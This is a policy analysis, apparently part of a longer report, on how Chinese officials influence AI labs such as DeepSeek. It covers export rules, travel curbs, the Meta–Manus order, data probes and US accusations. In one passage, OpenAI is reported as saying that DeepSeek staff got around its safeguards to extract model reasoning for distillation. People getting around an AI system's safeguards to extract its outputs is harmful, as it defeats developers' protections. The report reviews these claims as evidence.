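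The compute threshold is high by the standards of DeepSeek's earlier work. A common rule of thumb for training is six operations for each parameter that the model uses, multiplied by the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, used 37 billion parameters at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

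That is about a thirtieth of the threshold. The ranking condition is the hardest to plan for, because it depends on what other companies have released. A small, cheap model could need a licence when it came out but not six months later.

The ministry has not named any models. Rong estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all have more than two trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion but would meet the ranking condition. Rong still expects the draft to have little effect on that model, because DeepSeek has already published the weights and the draft exempts technology that is already public. ERNIE 5.0 is closed, so Baidu could not use that exemption.

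The exemption is narrower than it may sound. A model that DeepSeek has not yet released is not public, so its first release would still count as an export if it met one of the conditions. The ministry's spokesperson told the state news agency Xinhua (2026) that open-source releases would get automatic licences, so that companies could in effect export as soon as they reported. The treatment of a restricted model would therefore depend on how the lab supplied it:

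| What the lab does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Sells access abroad through an API (a connection for other software), a website or an app | Outside the controls |
| Supplies a light version that runs on a user's own device | Outside the controls |
| Keeps offering weights that it has already published | Outside the controls |
| Publishes the weights of a new model | Automatic licence |
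| Runs the model on its own cloud servers abroad | Automatic licence may be available |
| Installs a closed model on a foreign customer's servers | Ordinary licence |

On paper, the exemptions are generous to labs that publish their models or sell access online. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) suggests that DeepSeek and Alibaba could keep expanding abroad while Beijing gains more oversight of sensitive transfers. In a question-and-answer text on 凤凰网, the ministry said it had listened to leading companies before it published the draft. The labs may therefore have helped to obtain the exemptions, which would fit Milhaupt and Zheng's view that large companies have some influence over policy.

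Even an automatic licence would give officials advance notice of a release, which they lacked before, and they could later make the licence less automatic.

### The registration duty already in force

One requirement in the October announcement took effect before the consultation ended. Since 16 October, companies have had to register with the commerce ministry before exporting any of the listed technologies. The requirement also covers exports that were already under way on that date, and it lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect.

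A company must register if it transfers ownership of the technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign ownership or control. The ministry can add other cases by issuing a notice. On the form, the company must state who will receive the technology, in which country, for what purpose and at what expected price. A company making an open release can give only rather vague answers, since anyone in the world can download the weights.

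DeepSeek and MiniMax had both registered by 22 October, less than a week later. Yicai's *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026) attributes this to Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster. MiniMax confirmed its own registration to the Hong Kong stock exchange the next day. Its statement covered recently released models and others it expected to release, according to Yicai's *MINIMAX：完成若干近期已发布及预期将发布的模型的开源及海外授权使用所需的商务部技术出口登记手续* (2026). At least one lab has therefore told the ministry about models before releasing them.

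Registration is not a licence, and the announcement describes no decision that the ministry must make on it, although ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026) called DeepSeek's registration an "approval". DeepSeek's quick compliance is almost no evidence of a special relationship with the state. MiniMax, which has no recorded state shareholder, registered in the same week, and an independent firm that wanted to keep publishing its models would also have had strong reason to register promptly.

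## What officials have done to the labs

Chinese officials were intervening in AI companies well before the export rules of October 2026, mostly through private instructions. The table lists the known cases by the month they happened or first appeared in the press. "Anonymous" means that journalists relied on unnamed sources.

| Date | Action | Target | Evidence | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
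| January and February 2025 | Invitations to meet Li Qiang and Xi Jinping | Liang | Public | Liang attended |
| March 2025 | Limits on foreign travel, perhaps the company's own | DeepSeek researchers | Anonymous | Some staff gave up their passports |
| March 2025 | Screening of would-be investors by Zhejiang officials | DeepSeek | Anonymous | Unknown |
| August 2025 | Encouragement to use Huawei chips | DeepSeek | Anonymous | Training failed and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia |
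| April 2026 | Instruction to refuse US capital without clearance | Moonshot, StepFun and others | Anonymous | Unknown |
| April 2026 | Order to undo Meta's purchase of Manus | Manus and Meta | Public | The parties cancelled the deal |
| May 2026 | Wider travel curbs | Private AI companies | Anonymous | Officials later included some families |
| June and July 2026 | Talks on limiting foreign access to top models | Alibaba, ByteDance, Zhipu and others | Anonymous | The October draft left online access alone |
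| September 2026 | Investigation into user data | DeepSeek and Moonshot | Anonymous | No reported penalty |

### The Ant Group precedent

Officials had already shown with Ant Group how quickly they can overrule the owner of a large private company. On 24 October 2020 Jack Ma, who controlled Ant, criticised financial regulators in a speech in Shanghai. Regulators summoned him and two Ant executives on 2 November. The next day the Shanghai stock exchange suspended Ant's listing, two days before trading was due to start. In 2023 Ma gave up control of Ant, and his share of the votes fell from more than half to about 6%. Regulators fined the company about 7 billion yuan the same year.

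Officials had power over Ant because it needed their permission to lend and to list. Ma's votes did not help him, and neither did Ant's other shareholders, who included the national pension fund and a state insurer. DeepSeek needs fewer licences than a lender, but its planned Shanghai listing would give officials similar power over it, because the exchange and the securities regulator would both have to approve the listing.

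### Meetings with the leadership

The state broadcaster showed Liang at Premier Li Qiang's symposium on 20 January 2025, as Fidelity notes. DeepSeek released R1, the model that made it famous, on the same day, so officials must have chosen him before R1's success, perhaps because DeepSeek-V3 had impressed specialists in December. The invitation shows that officials were already watching the lab, but not that they were directing it.

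On 17 February Xi Jinping met private business leaders, including Liang and Jack Ma. Ma's presence suggests that an invitation is a sign of current favour, which officials can give or withdraw regardless of who controls the company.

### Passports and travel

In March 2025 The Information reported, citing three people familiar with the company, that DeepSeek's executives had restricted foreign travel for some of its AI developers. Developers had to hand in their passports, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns*. DeepSeek then had about 130 employees, and it is unclear how many the restrictions covered.

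These first reports did not establish that the state was behind the limits, and DeepSeek could have had its own reasons for them. It publishes its model weights, but its researchers know a great deal about training that is not in the published papers, and foreign rivals would pay well for that knowledge. But The Wall Street Journal had reported earlier that month that the authorities were warning leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers against visiting the United States. According to The Decoder, officials feared that travellers might leak information, that American companies might acquire valuable technology, or that the US might detain executives as a bargaining chip. DeepSeek's executives may have been following official advice or guessing what officials wanted, and either would look like a company decision from outside.

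Later reports point more clearly to the government. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* cites a May 2026 Bloomberg report that top researchers at other private AI companies also had to surrender their passports. Some heard that this was company policy, others that it was government guidance. The stated reason was that their work might expose them to state or commercial secrets. So many companies would be unlikely to choose the same unusual measure independently, although some could have copied DeepSeek.

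By September, officials were telling some AI specialists directly about wider limits. The spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives needed Beijing's approval even for short trips abroad, according to InternetUA's summary of a Bloomberg report (2026). A company could hardly impose this rule on its executives' families, so the rule must have come from the state.

The sources disagree about when the travel limits began. The Next Web dates DeepSeek's to 2026, but The Information reported them in 2025. According to InternetUA, Bloomberg reported that the authorities have restricted travel by leading specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek since early 2026. Both dates could be right if DeepSeek's executives acted first and officials took over later. In that case, the 2025 limits are poor evidence of state control, much weaker than the 2026 ones.

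National rules followed on 15 September 2026. They allow exit bans on people the authorities consider a danger to industrial or technological security, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). Before then, The Next Web had described the passport requirement as an exit ban in practice, which officials applied informally and without court review.

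### The order to unwind the Manus deal

The most forceful public intervention concerned Manus, which had cut its Chinese workforce as well as moving to Singapore before Meta agreed to buy it. The dispute took about eight months:

- In December 2025 Meta announced the purchase, at a valuation of more than $2 billion.
- On 8 January 2026 China's commerce ministry announced an assessment of the deal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of the Foreign Investment Security Review Mechanism issued prohibition decision*.
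- In March the National Development and Reform Commission summoned the founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from Singapore to Beijing. After questioning them, officials told them they could not leave China, The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus* (2026) reports.
- On 27 April the Commission's office for reviewing foreign investment prohibited the acquisition and told the parties to undo it.
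- In August Manus said it would operate independently again, according to CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal* (2026).

The April order was one sentence long and did not name Meta, according to OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026). It gave no reasons. The law firm O'Melveny points out that the order referred to the Manus "project" rather than a company, perhaps to stress that officials were focusing on the underlying Chinese business, not its Singapore registration.

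Zhou (2026), a Beijing lawyer, suggests several likely reasons for prohibiting the takeover of Manus in *The Meta-Manus deal*. Manus had developed its technology largely in China, so selling the company might have counted as exporting controlled technology. It may also have held sensitive data connected to China. Officials probably also saw its move to Singapore as an attempt to avoid regulation, and did not want to strengthen a large American competitor. Zhou thinks this was the first publicly reported prohibition of a foreign takeover in Chinese AI under the review rules that took effect in 2021.

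Those rules let officials order a completed deal undone, but such an order is hard to enforce against a company in Singapore and a buyer in California. It probably helped that the founders were in China. Officials had barred them from leaving a month before issuing the order, so they could already put pressure on the two people Meta most needed. Liang lives in China, and most of DeepSeek's staff presumably do too, so officials would have at least as much leverage over them.

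The order does not show that Manus was an arm of the state. If it had been, officials could have stopped the sale before Meta announced it. Governments also block foreign takeovers of ordinary private companies. Zhou compares the Chinese process to the American one, in which a government committee reviews foreign acquisitions for security risks.

### Who may invest

The Manus deal also affected companies that were not for sale. On 24 April 2026, three days before the order, Bloomberg reported that the Commission and other agencies had told several private technology companies to reject capital from the US unless the government explicitly approved it. Bloomberg Law's *China to Curb US Investment in Tech Companies After Meta Deal* (2026) names Moonshot as one of them, citing one person. A Reuters summary adds StepFun. Reuters first wrote that regulators had also "told" ByteDance about similar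 restrictions, then corrected this to say that they had "decided on" them, so ByteDance may not have been told by then.

This instruction seems to have gone further than the published investment rules. As Zhou describes them, those rules require a foreign investor in key technologies to file for review if it would gain actual control of the company. "Control" includes material influence over decisions, staff, finances or technology, but a small American stake without voting rights would normally fall outside that definition. The reported instruction covered American money in general, so a lab that obeyed it was probably doing more than general law required, much like the cooking oil producers that froze their prices when the same Commission told them to.

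Nobody has reported whether Moonshot or StepFun turned an American investor away as a result. The Next Web reports that Moonshot and several other start-ups considered moving their registration from overseas to mainland China. They had seen what happened to Manus, and Beijing had signalled that companies registered abroad would find it harder to list at home.

In March 2025, Zhejiang's government began screening DeepSeek's potential investors before they could meet the company's leaders in person, two anonymous people told The Information. This is more informative than an invitation from the premier, because provincial governments do not normally decide who may meet the head of a private company. But Liang may have welcomed the help, since he was turning investors down anyway. Nobody has reported that officials kept out an investor he wanted, which would matter much more. It is unclear whether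 the screening continued into the 2026 funding rounds.

### The funding pause of July 2026

DeepSeek suspended its second round in July 2026, just after remarks attributed to Liang about China's dependence on Nvidia chips had spread online. Officials promoting Chinese chips might well have disliked the remarks, so one might suspect an official order behind the suspension.

The available evidence points to Liang's own frustration instead. Fan and Li's sources called it only part of the reason, but their article mentions no government instruction, and later events make a punishment unlikely. In July DeepSeek was seeking at least 10 billion yuan at a valuation of at least 480 billion before the new money. By November it had raised about ten times that minimum at a valuation of 500 billion, and several state-owned companies had invested. Ant's listing, by contrast, never resumed. There is no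 positive evidence that officials asked DeepSeek for a short delay, though they could have done so without leaving a trace.

### Huawei's chips

In August 2025 the Financial Times, citing three people, reported that after the release of R1 officials had encouraged DeepSeek to replace Nvidia's processors with Huawei's Ascend chips (insideHPC, *DeepSeek Model Delay Forces Use of NVIDIA GPUs*, 2025). DeepSeek tried to train its next model, R2, on the Ascend chips but ran into persistent technical problems, which delayed the model. Huawei sent engineers to help, but the team still could not complete a successful training run (The Decoder, *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*). DeepSeek then used Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for inference, or running the trained model.

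This is one of the few cases in which officials' wishes seem to have hurt DeepSeek, which lost time while competitors were releasing new models. But DeepSeek also had commercial reasons to try the Ascend chips. American export controls had made its supply of Nvidia processors uncertain, and being able to train on Chinese chips would make it less vulnerable to shortages. An independent company might have tried the same thing without official encouragement.

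While officials reviewed the security of Nvidia's processors, they urged Chinese AI companies in general, not just DeepSeek, to buy domestic ones, according to *China Reconsiders U.S. AI Processors*, which draws on a Wall Street Journal report.

DeepSeek's return to Nvidia shows that officials' encouragement to use other chips was not an absolute order, or that they relaxed it when those chips failed. There are no reports that officials penalized DeepSeek. An arm of the state might also have switched back, since its superiors would have wanted a working model too. It would help to know whether Liang asked for permission first, because an independent firm would not have needed to.

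### Talks about foreign access to top models

In the summer of 2026 officials met AI companies to discuss limiting overseas access to China's most advanced models. Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai) took part, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). The talks also covered tougher penalties for stealing AI technology and, reportedly, who may fund the labs. American models such as Anthropic's Mythos had made officials more anxious to protect Chinese technology.

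Limits on access would have hurt the labs, which had won foreign customers by offering capable models cheaply. The export controls the ministries proposed in October were much milder because they exempted online access.

The companies may have talked officials out of a stricter plan. Officials may just as well have raised it only to hear objections, or decided on their own that foreign users of Chinese models were an advantage. Given the outcome, officials probably considered the labs' commercial interests. The outcome is little evidence about DeepSeek, because The Straits Times does not list it among the participants, though its list is incomplete.

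### The investigation of DeepSeek and Moonshot

In September 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China began investigating whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had let sensitive user data reach the American AI company Anthropic. The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* first reported the investigation, citing people with knowledge of the matter.

The investigation began with a report Anthropic published on 10 September. Anthropic accused seven Chinese companies of secretly passing their customers' requests to its Claude models and collecting the answers, a practice it calls illicit distillation. The Cyberspace Administration summoned all seven, then focused on DeepSeek and Moonshot and questioned staff at both, according to *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026).

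One of the journalists who broke the story attributed the focus on DeepSeek and Moonshot to the detailed examples in Anthropic's report. The amount of traffic does not explain it. By Anthropic's count, Alibaba was responsible for more than 151 million of roughly 190 million exchanges, Moonshot for about 23 million and DeepSeek for just over 12 million.

This is the clearest reported case of DeepSeek having to account for its conduct in Bovens's sense. Regulators questioned its staff about something it had allegedly done, and they could order its products off the market. They had not decided on a penalty when Stan wrote on 22 September, and nobody has reported an outcome since. DeepSeek registered its open releases with the commerce ministry a month later, so the investigation did not stop its business abroad.

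Anthropic's accusation, if true, is also some evidence that DeepSeek is not an arm of the state. If the state directed its everyday work, DeepSeek would probably not send Chinese users' sensitive data to an American company, unless one part of the government did not know what another had allowed. An independent or steerable firm might do it to improve its models and hope that regulators would not notice.

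### How reliable the record is

The meetings with China's leaders and the Manus order are the only public interventions in the table. The meetings imposed no requirements, and the order was not aimed at DeepSeek. Every report of officials putting pressure on DeepSeek itself relies on anonymous sources, and none cites a named witness.

Some anonymous reports about the whole industry have held up fairly well. The Straits Times carried the report on export limits in July, and the ministries published milder draft rules in October. Reports of informal travel curbs came before the national exit rules. In both cases, officials seem to have used private pressure or consultation first and written rules later. This makes it more likely that the journalists had good sources, but it doesn't confirm the details about any one lab.

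Among the reports on DeepSeek, those about travel limits have the best support. The Information and Bloomberg reported on the limits separately, and The Wall Street Journal reported the official warnings around the same time. Only the Financial Times reported the chip episode, citing three sources, and only The Information reported the investor screening, citing two.

The record is also incomplete, and could overstate or understate officials' influence over the labs. If an official privately phoned Liang to ask him to drop a project, the call would probably never become known, whether he agreed or ignored the request. The known cases therefore show which methods officials have used, but not how often officials intervene or how often labs refuse.

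### Whether self-funding made a difference

Until June 2026, DeepSeek had no outside investors, while Moonshot, StepFun and Zhipu did. If ownership affects how officials treat a lab, there should be a difference between how they treated DeepSeek and how they treated the other three before that date.

Self-funding may have given DeepSeek more freedom. Officials could put pressure on Moonshot and StepFun by limiting whose money they could take, because both labs depended on outside money. The reports on the instruction about US capital do not name DeepSeek. Even if it received the same instruction, refusing American investors would have made little difference to a lab living on Liang's fortune.

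Officials appear to have treated DeepSeek differently from other labs in two ways that could reflect its ownership, but its sudden fame explains both at least as well. The travel limits appeared at DeepSeek more than a year before the press reported them at other private companies, and no other lab is known to have had a provincial government screening its visitors. In early 2025, DeepSeek was the Chinese lab that foreign companies most wanted to learn from and investors most wanted to buy into.

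The travel curbs of 2026 come closest to a fair test of whether outside shareholders protect a lab, since they applied to staff at both DeepSeek and Alibaba, a listed company with many such shareholders. There are no reports that Alibaba resisted or received easier terms. Alibaba fared better in the data investigation, as one would expect if strong shareholders offer protection. But regulators still concentrated on Moonshot, which also had outside investors, and DeepSeek had investors by then too.

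Manus, which Meta had bought outright, had the most powerful outside shareholder and received the harshest treatment. The prediction that outside shareholders protect a company assumes that they can resist officials, and doesn't account for the possibility that a foreign shareholder is the reason officials intervene. The known investors in DeepSeek's 2026 rounds were Chinese companies and funds, so they were much less likely to provoke such an order.

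## What foreign governments allege, and what is known of military use

The US government and Congress have made the most serious accusations against DeepSeek. They say it sends Americans' data to China, evades export controls, copies American models and helps the Chinese army. Some of these claims have good public evidence, but they are mostly the ones that reveal little about who directs the lab. Evidence that DeepSeek willingly helps the army would reveal more, but officials have kept most of what they have secret.

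### Data and China Mobile

The US House of Representatives' bipartisan Select Committee on China published *DeepSeek Unmasked* in April 2025. Its main claims concern censorship, data, chips and copying. It also describes links between DeepSeek and state research programmes.

The committee wrote that DeepSeek sends Americans' chat histories, device details and typing patterns to China through infrastructure connected to the state-owned operator China Mobile. American regulators barred China Mobile from the US market in 2019.

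DeepSeek acknowledges in its privacy policy that user data goes to China. The evidence that data goes to the telecom operator China Mobile is weaker. The security firm Feroot found links to the operator in the code of DeepSeek's web login page. The Associated Press reported that researchers saw no data going to China Mobile in tests from North America but could not rule it out for other users. The committee conceded that the extent of transmission "remains unconfirmed", yet on the same page it made the much stronger claim that DeepSeek "ensures" that Americans' data travels through networks the Chinese government controls.

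The links may have an ordinary explanation. China Mobile has about a billion mobile customers, and a Chinese app might connect to it to let them sign in with their phone numbers.

Even if the committee was right about China Mobile, its claim would matter less than it seems, because Chinese security agencies can legally demand data from DeepSeek's servers whichever company carries the traffic. The claim would suggest state direction only if officials had told DeepSeek to use China Mobile, or if China Mobile were copying the data for officials. China Mobile's purchase of about 1.3% of DeepSeek in late 2026 is not evidence of where login data went in early 2025.

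The committee also noted that DeepSeek sent much of its data without proper encryption, and asked why anyone would design an app this way. Carelessness is a more likely explanation than intent, because a Chinese intelligence service would hardly want other countries' spies to be able to read the app's traffic.

China's foreign ministry said in February 2025 that the government had never asked companies to collect or store data illegally, and never would. The statement does not address lawful demands for data.

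### Zhejiang Lab and the innovation corridor

The committee called DeepSeek's connections to state interests "significant" and gave three main examples. DeepSeek works in the Hangzhou Chengxi Science and Technology Innovation Corridor, a government-subsidised district. DeepSeek and High-Flyer have "ties" to Zhejiang Lab, a research institute that China's science ministry considers strategically important. Liang studied under Xiang Zhiyu, whose research includes drone swarms.

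All three rely on articles from the Jamestown Foundation, an American research organisation, or on a Hangzhou planning document. *DeepSeek's Background Raises Multiple Concerns* (Brazil, 2025) describes the corridor as an attempt to build a Chinese Silicon Valley. But the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek, Unitree, and the Six Dragons* points out that local governments were investing in Hangzhou's technology companies long before DeepSeek existed. An independent start-up would have good reasons to work there, including subsidies and a supply of engineers.

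DeepSeek's alleged ties to Zhejiang Lab could be better evidence, but the committee did not say what they were. A contract letting the lab set DeepSeek's research goals would be strong evidence of state direction, while a shared seminar or a former employee would be almost none. The link through Liang's teacher is weaker still, since a professor's military research does not show what a former student does years later.

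### Chips

The committee wrote that DeepSeek reportedly uses tens of thousands of Nvidia chips "currently restricted" from export to China. It relied on an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that DeepSeek had access to at least 60,000 chips. Most of these chips were once legal to sell to China.

| Chip | Estimated number | When Nvidia could sell it to China without a licence |
|---|---|---|
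| A100 | 10,000 | Until 2022 |
| H800 | 10,000 | Until late 2023 |
| H20 | 30,000 | Until April 2025 |
| H100 | 10,000 | Never in quantity, because the 2022 restrictions covered it |

Claims Journal's *DeepSeek Poses ‘Profound’ Security Threat, US House Panel Claims* (2025) notes that Nvidia had designed the H20 to comply with earlier American rules. On 15 April 2025, the American government told Nvidia that it would need a licence for the H20, according to Tech Policy Press' *US House Select Committee Report Accuses DeepSeek of Spying*. The House committee published its findings the next day. The A100s match High-Flyer's second cluster. On these figures, only the 10,000 H100s would clearly point to smuggling or another way around the rules.

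Outsiders cannot easily check whether DeepSeek has the H100s. Nvidia told Reuters in June 2025 that its own review indicated DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. Nvidia had an obvious interest in saying so, but it also knew more about its customers than most. Brazil writes that DeepSeek has not released its training code, so nobody can verify from the published material which hardware it used.

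The committee also wrote that Singapore had charged three people in connection with illegal exports of Nvidia chips to DeepSeek. It cites a Reuters article with a more cautious headline, which describes a fraud charge in a case that the media had linked to Nvidia chips. Singapore denies that restricted chips reach China through its territory.

If DeepSeek bought smuggled chips, it probably helped someone break American law, but that would not show that the state was behind the purchase. In a later report, the House Select Committee on China itself argued that China cannot make enough advanced AI chips. Any ambitious Chinese lab would therefore want Nvidia's, whether or not the state directed it. Evidence that a state agency had bought the chips and allocated them to DeepSeek would be far more informative about the state's role.

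### Copying American models

Distillation means training one model on another model's answers. The committee judged it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had distilled American models, in breach of their owners' terms of service. It wrote that DeepSeek staff had used aliases and bought dozens of accounts through a network of international banking channels.

The best public evidence is a passage in OpenAI's letter to the committee. OpenAI said that DeepSeek employees had got around its safeguards to extract its models' reasoning, and had used its models to grade answers and filter training data. It also said that DeepSeek's R1 had phrasing and reasoning patterns similar to those of its own models. These similarities alone are weak evidence, because the web contains a lot of text written by OpenAI's models. Account records would be much stronger evidence, but OpenAI has not published them.

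DeepSeek's researchers told the referees of their 2025 article in Nature that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but accepted that its underlying model had probably learned from some AI-written text on the web.

The case against DeepSeek has since become stronger. In September 2026 three US agencies, the NSA, FBI and CISA, accused it of running organised campaigns since late 2024 to extract data from Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies also said DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for training costs left out the cost of this data. In February, before its September report on seven companies, Anthropic had already accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of copying Claude. These sources overlap, since the agencies probably relied partly on the companies' records, but several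 American developers now describe similar conduct.

So DeepSeek probably copied American models to some extent. But this is weak evidence that the state directed it, because copying a leading competitor is a cheap way to catch up. The agencies also accused Moonshot, Alibaba, StepFun, Zhipu and MiniMax, although MiniMax has no recorded state shareholder.

### How the claims grew

The committee's report contained little new evidence. CyberScoop's *House investigation into DeepSeek teases out funding, security realities* describes the report as adding detail to what was known about DeepSeek's resources, and most of the report's footnotes cite news articles and earlier research. Politicians then presented some of the claims with more confidence than the committee had.

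The House Select Committee on China's Republican press release, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), said that DeepSeek "was trained" on unlawfully obtained material. The committee Democrats' version, *Krishnamoorthi, Moolenaar Release Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), kept the word "likely". Both described DeepSeek's owner as linked to the Communist Party and "ideologically aligned with Xi Jinping Thought". In the full report, that phrase referred to the government's plan for the Hangzhou corridor, and Chinese government plans routinely invoke Xi's ideas. The committee gave no evidence about the beliefs of Liang or his company.

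A year later, the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) cited *DeepSeek Unmasked* in a letter to Airbnb as a finding about "state-backed models". DeepSeek had no state shareholder in April 2025, and the report had not shown that the state paid for DeepSeek's models. Someone who read only the letter might think the report had established state backing.

### The statement to Reuters

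In June 2025 a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations and would probably continue to do so. The official said this support went "above and beyond" access to open models, according to Capital Brief's *US accuses DeepSeek of aiding China’s military, evading export controls*. This is the most important accusation against DeepSeek because, if true, the lab chose to help the state.

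NDTV's *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls* reports that the official also alleged that DeepSeek shared user data with Beijing's surveillance apparatus and used shell companies in Southeast Asia to seek restricted chips. If true, the claim about user data would be stronger evidence of cooperation than the links to China Mobile, but it would not show whether DeepSeek volunteered the data or was obeying the intelligence and data laws that apply to every Chinese company.

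Outsiders have almost no way to check these claims, because officials did not publish a contract, a date or an example of the data that DeepSeek had supposedly shared. The official spoke anonymously and declined to say whether DeepSeek had succeeded in evading the export controls. DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters' questions, but it rarely answers journalists and would have to keep any intelligence work secret.

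### What procurement records show

The official said DeepSeek appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), according to TVB News' *US official* (2025). Reuters could not verify the count. After its own search, Reuters reported in October 2025 that it had seen a dozen PLA tenders from that year that named DeepSeek's models, and only one that named Alibaba's Qwen.

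The two figures need not conflict. The official's count also included organisations linked to the defence industry, and one document can mention DeepSeek several times. The official may also have had records that journalists could not find. Both counts suggest that the army wants to use DeepSeek's models, but neither is a count of contracts with DeepSeek. In a tender, a military hospital could invite bids for a server with DeepSeek installed, and any contractor could download the weights and win the order.

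Military use can involve a lab to very different degrees:

| Military use | What DeepSeek does | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The army or a contractor downloads open weights | Nothing, and it may not even know | Tenders that name its models |
| The army buys a service, such as technical support | Knowingly sells to a military customer | The anonymous official's statement |
| The army orders new work | Builds or trains something to military requirements | None |

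Military downloads of DeepSeek's models are almost no evidence about the company's relationship with the state. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on American servers and had not paid a Chinese developer. The PLA can likewise run DeepSeek's models without DeepSeek working for it.

Selling a service to the army would show that DeepSeek knew who its customer was and was willing to help. The State Department official said DeepSeek had provided technology services to PLA research institutions, which would count as this kind of help. But independent companies also sell to armies. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, and few people would call them arms of the state on that basis. A sale would be stronger evidence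 of state control if DeepSeek had made it reluctantly or at a loss because officials insisted.

No public document shows that DeepSeek has done commissioned military work. Such work would be the best evidence that the company is an arm of the state, especially if military goals took up much of its research. A single paid project would not be enough, since defence contractors everywhere do this kind of work.

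Accusers do not always distinguish between these cases. In January 2026 John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the Select Committee, wrote that Nvidia had given DeepSeek extensive technical help with models that the Chinese military later used. *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military* (Nellis, 2026) reports that he relied on documents from Nvidia. Those documents may well show how Nvidia helped DeepSeek, but the military could have used the finished models without help from either company.

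### Where the US lists stand

The US Department of Defense keeps the Section 1260H list of "Chinese military companies", a term that is defined broadly. The Commerce Department keeps the Entity List, and American suppliers need licences, which are hard to get, to sell to companies on it.

| Company | Section 1260H list | Entity List |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Not on the June 2026 list | Approved in 2025, but unpublished as of June 2026 |
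| Zhipu | No listing reported | Listed |
| Alibaba | Listed | No listing reported |
| Baidu | Listed | No listing reported |

The Section 1260H list of Chinese military companies had 188 entries in June 2026 (Stan, *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree*, 2026). A ban on direct defence contracts with these companies took effect on 30 June. Alibaba and Baidu both reject the label (Liu, *Pentagon blacklist raises spectre of investment curbs for Chinese tech firms*, 2026), and Alibaba threatened legal action (Tech Times, *Pentagon Bans Alibaba, Baidu, BYD From Defense Contracts June 30*, 2026).

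DeepSeek's absence from the Department's list is slightly surprising, because congressional Republicans had asked for its inclusion. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) describes a letter urging the Department to list DeepSeek, Unitree, WuXi and 14 other companies. The Department did list Unitree and WuXi AppTec. Perhaps it lacked evidence about DeepSeek that it was willing to defend in court. It may also have wanted to avoid a quarrel with Beijing, although it was willing to offend Alibaba, which is much larger.

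In 2025, a committee of several US agencies approved DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies for the other list, the Entity List. The Trump administration then held back publication to avoid tension with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026), which relays a Reuters report based on two anonymous sources. There are no reports that the administration has since published DeepSeek's listing. Beijing calls such sanctions an abuse of export controls, according to TVB News' *US delays blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026).

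The approval gives the State Department official's claims some support, since several agencies reviewed the case and agreed to act. But it does not independently confirm them, because the State Department has a seat on the committee and the agencies may all have used the same intelligence. They could also have approved the listing over chips or copying. The Entity List covers companies that act against American security or foreign policy interests, and a company can do that without taking orders from any government.

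### The House report of November 2026

On 20 November 2026 Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, published a joint report on Chinese open-weight models. They had questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The report found that American companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best American ones (House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China, 2026). According to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), its 12 recommendations include barring the models from federal contract work and building an American alternative.

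The chairmen wrote that Chinese developers increasingly "answer to Beijing", an argument based partly on money and policy. They say state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing help the labs survive heavy losses. China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a Chinese state academy have described a strategy of cheap exports that make foreign users dependent.

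This is good evidence that the state wants Chinese models to spread abroad. It is weaker evidence that the state makes labs publish them, since a government can adopt a strategy that companies had already chosen for their own reasons. The argument about money also fits DeepSeek less well than some other labs, because state investors hold only about 5% of the company, almost all of it without voting rights, and its first models relied on High-Flyer's money.

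The chairmen's strongest case concerns Zhipu. They devote an annex to the company and the PLA Cyberspace Force, the Chinese military's cyber branch, but none to DeepSeek. They also cite an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete cyber exploits on its own, about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. A private company could also publish a model that dangerous, so the finding does not show that Zhipu works with the military. The chairmen also cite press reports that someone used a DeepSeek model to break into South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026. Anyone can download such a model, so its use does not show that DeepSeek was involved.

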